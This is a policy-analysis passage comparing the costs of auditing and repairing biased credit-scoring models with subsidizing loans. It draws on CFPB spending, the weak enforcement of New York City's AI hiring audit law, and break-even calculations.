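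Private audits may also be declining. In a lawsuit that the National Fair Housing Alliance and others brought against the CFPB, two fair-lending consultancies say they have lost work as lenders adjust to the new Regulation B. The consultancies have an interest in the outcome, but their claim fits with earlier evidence, since lenders told Black and colleagues that they test mainly because examiners might ask.

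### What an audit costs

Most of the cost of an audit is skilled labor. Figures from the Federal Reserve OIG allow a rough estimate for a public examiner. The CFPB spent $483.9 million on salaries and benefits in the 13 months to January 2026 and had 1,623 employees in April 2025, or about $275,000 per employee a year. If five examiners spend eight weeks on one lender, their time costs about $210,000. Travel adds at most $30,000, since the agency spent about $500,000 a month on all staff travel in 2024, when it completed 200 examinations. The total is about $240,000, and the main assumption is the size of the team.

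The lender spends more, because it has to supply data, answer questions and repair the model. Suppose, in round numbers, that the audit costs it $500,000 and that rebuilding, checking and installing the model costs another $1 million. At the CFPB's average staff cost, that $1.5 million would pay for about five and a half people for a year.

The same $1.5 million bill comes to $15 a loan for a lender that makes 100,000 loans and $1,500 a loan for one that makes 1,000. Small lenders could share the cost by using a common model and having one auditor test it. Each lender would still have to check the results on its own applicants, because a model that is fair to one bank's customers can be unfair to another's.

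### A law that required audits but barely enforced them

New York City has tried to make audits more common by requiring them. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects job applicants, not borrowers, but it offers evidence of what happens when a government orders audits and does little to check them. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for gaps by race and sex, and must publish a summary and notify applicants. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

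For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months later. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the tool outweighs every other factor in the decision or can overrule a person's judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is hiding a bad result.

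A longer search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to one industry report. Not all such software scores people, so the true shortfall is smaller than those figures suggest. The city keeps no central collection of reports, and some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address.

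The penalties give employers little reason to publish their audits. A fine runs from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. The city also waited for complaints, but job seekers can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

Even a published audit need not change anything, because the law sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to fix or drop a biased tool. Most published results met the usual benchmark of 0.8 for the ratio between groups' selection rates, but Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could hide worse results. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women who had left the question about sex blank, the true rate for women is 42 out of 120, and the ratio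 is 0.70.

In December 2025 the New York state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that city staff found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

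Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because there are no comparable figures from before it took effect. It does show that a legal duty to audit reaches few people if companies decide for themselves whether they are covered and nobody inspects their systems. Lending regulators avoided both problems as long as they examined models. A lender can't easily deny that it makes loans, and an examiner can demand the model and the applications without waiting for a complaint.

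### When a repair costs less than a subsidy

The cost of an audit and repair hardly depends on how many people apply, while the cost of a subsidy grows with every loan. If F is the cost of the audit and repair and c is the cost of one extra loan to the group under the subsidy, the two cost the same when the number of extra loans is:

N = F ÷ c

With F = $1.5 million and c = $1,000, N is 1,500. The subsidy is cheaper for fewer than 1,500 extra loans, and the repaired model is cheaper for more.

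How soon a lender makes 1,500 extra loans to Black applicants depends on how many apply. The fairer model in the earlier example approved 50 more of every 1,000 Black applicants. If everyone it approves takes the loan, a lender with 10,000 Black applicants a year makes 500 extra loans to them a year and reaches 1,500 in three years. A lender with 100,000 takes less than four months, and one with 1,000 takes 30 years.

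A repaired model also needs regular retesting and further repairs, because each new version can bring the gap back. Suppose this upkeep costs $300,000 a year. For the lender with 10,000 Black applicants, subsidizing the 500 extra loans would have cost $500,000 a year. The repair therefore saves $200,000 a year and covers its initial cost in seven and a half years. For the lender with 1,000 Black applicants, the upkeep alone costs six times as much as subsidizing its 50 extra loans.

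Other assumptions matter as much as size. The table changes one at a time and leaves out the upkeep.

| Change | Extra loans needed before the repair is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 1,500 |
| Each extra loan under the subsidy costs $6,750 | 222 |
| The repaired model causes a few more defaults | 1,820 |
| Half of audited lenders ignore the finding | 3,000 |
| Nine in ten ignore it | 15,000 |
| All of them ignore it | The repair never becomes cheaper |
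| The subsidy ends after 600 loans and lending continues | The repair never becomes cheaper |

The earlier figure of $6,750 per extra loan is for an incentive that raises lending by 8%. An increase of that size is realistic, so $1,000 per extra loan understates the subsidy's cost.

The row on defaults assumes that the new model causes two more defaults among 1,020 loans of $10,000 each. The lender loses 40 cents on the dollar plus 4 cents of earnings on these two loans, which comes to $8,800, or $176 for each of the 50 extra loans to Black applicants.

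The rows on ignored findings assume that the lender pays for the whole job before an executive rejects the new model. If half of lenders reject it, two lenders spend $3 million to put one repaired model into use, which then has to bring in 3,000 loans. The share of lenders that ignore a finding has probably risen now that federal examiners no longer ask about alternatives. That would weaken the case for audits more than any likely change in their price.

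An early end to the subsidy can help or hurt, depending on why it ends. If the bank has learned that the borrowers are safe and keeps lending, a subsidy that stops after 600 loans costs $600,000 in total, which is less than a $1.5 million repair no matter how many loans the bank makes. The subsidy is the cheaper remedy only if the bank learns this within 1,500 loans, or within 500 if it must also spend $1 million rebuilding its model to use what it learned.

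If the money runs out, the extra lending may stop, as it did at banks in Philadelphia when neighborhoods lost their eligibility under the Community Reinvestment Act. The 600 borrowers keep their loans, but the lender assesses later applicants with the old model. To help them, the funder has to keep paying $1,000 per loan, and the repair still becomes cheaper after 1,500 loans.

These totals also don't show who pays. The public usually pays for a subsidy, while a lender pays for most of an audit and passes some of the cost on to customers. If a government counts only its own spending, a $240,000 examination breaks even with a subsidy of $1,000 a loan at 240 loans. A fairer model can also take loans away from some applicants, as it did from 50 White applicants, whereas a subsidy can add loans without taking any away.

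### Testing the two remedies against each other

The break-even figures rest on assumptions because the evidence on each remedy comes from different lenders. The studies of the Paycheck Protection Program, the Community Reinvestment Act and loan guarantees measure incentives. Relman Colfax, Coots and colleagues, and Gillis and colleagues studied audits or searches for fairer models. None of this work compares the two remedies directly, and Bouyamourn and Tolbert did not measure how quickly either one acts.

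One large lender could run such a comparison by randomly assigning applicants to its old model, a repaired model, or the old model with a guarantee for people with thin credit files. To detect a rise in Black applicants' approval rate from 42% to 47%, it would need about 1,550 Black applicants in each group. To tell the two remedies apart if one raised the rate to 47% and the other to 49%, it would need about 9,800 in each. It could find that many within a year or two, but it would have to wait another two years to learn how many of the new borrowers defaulted.
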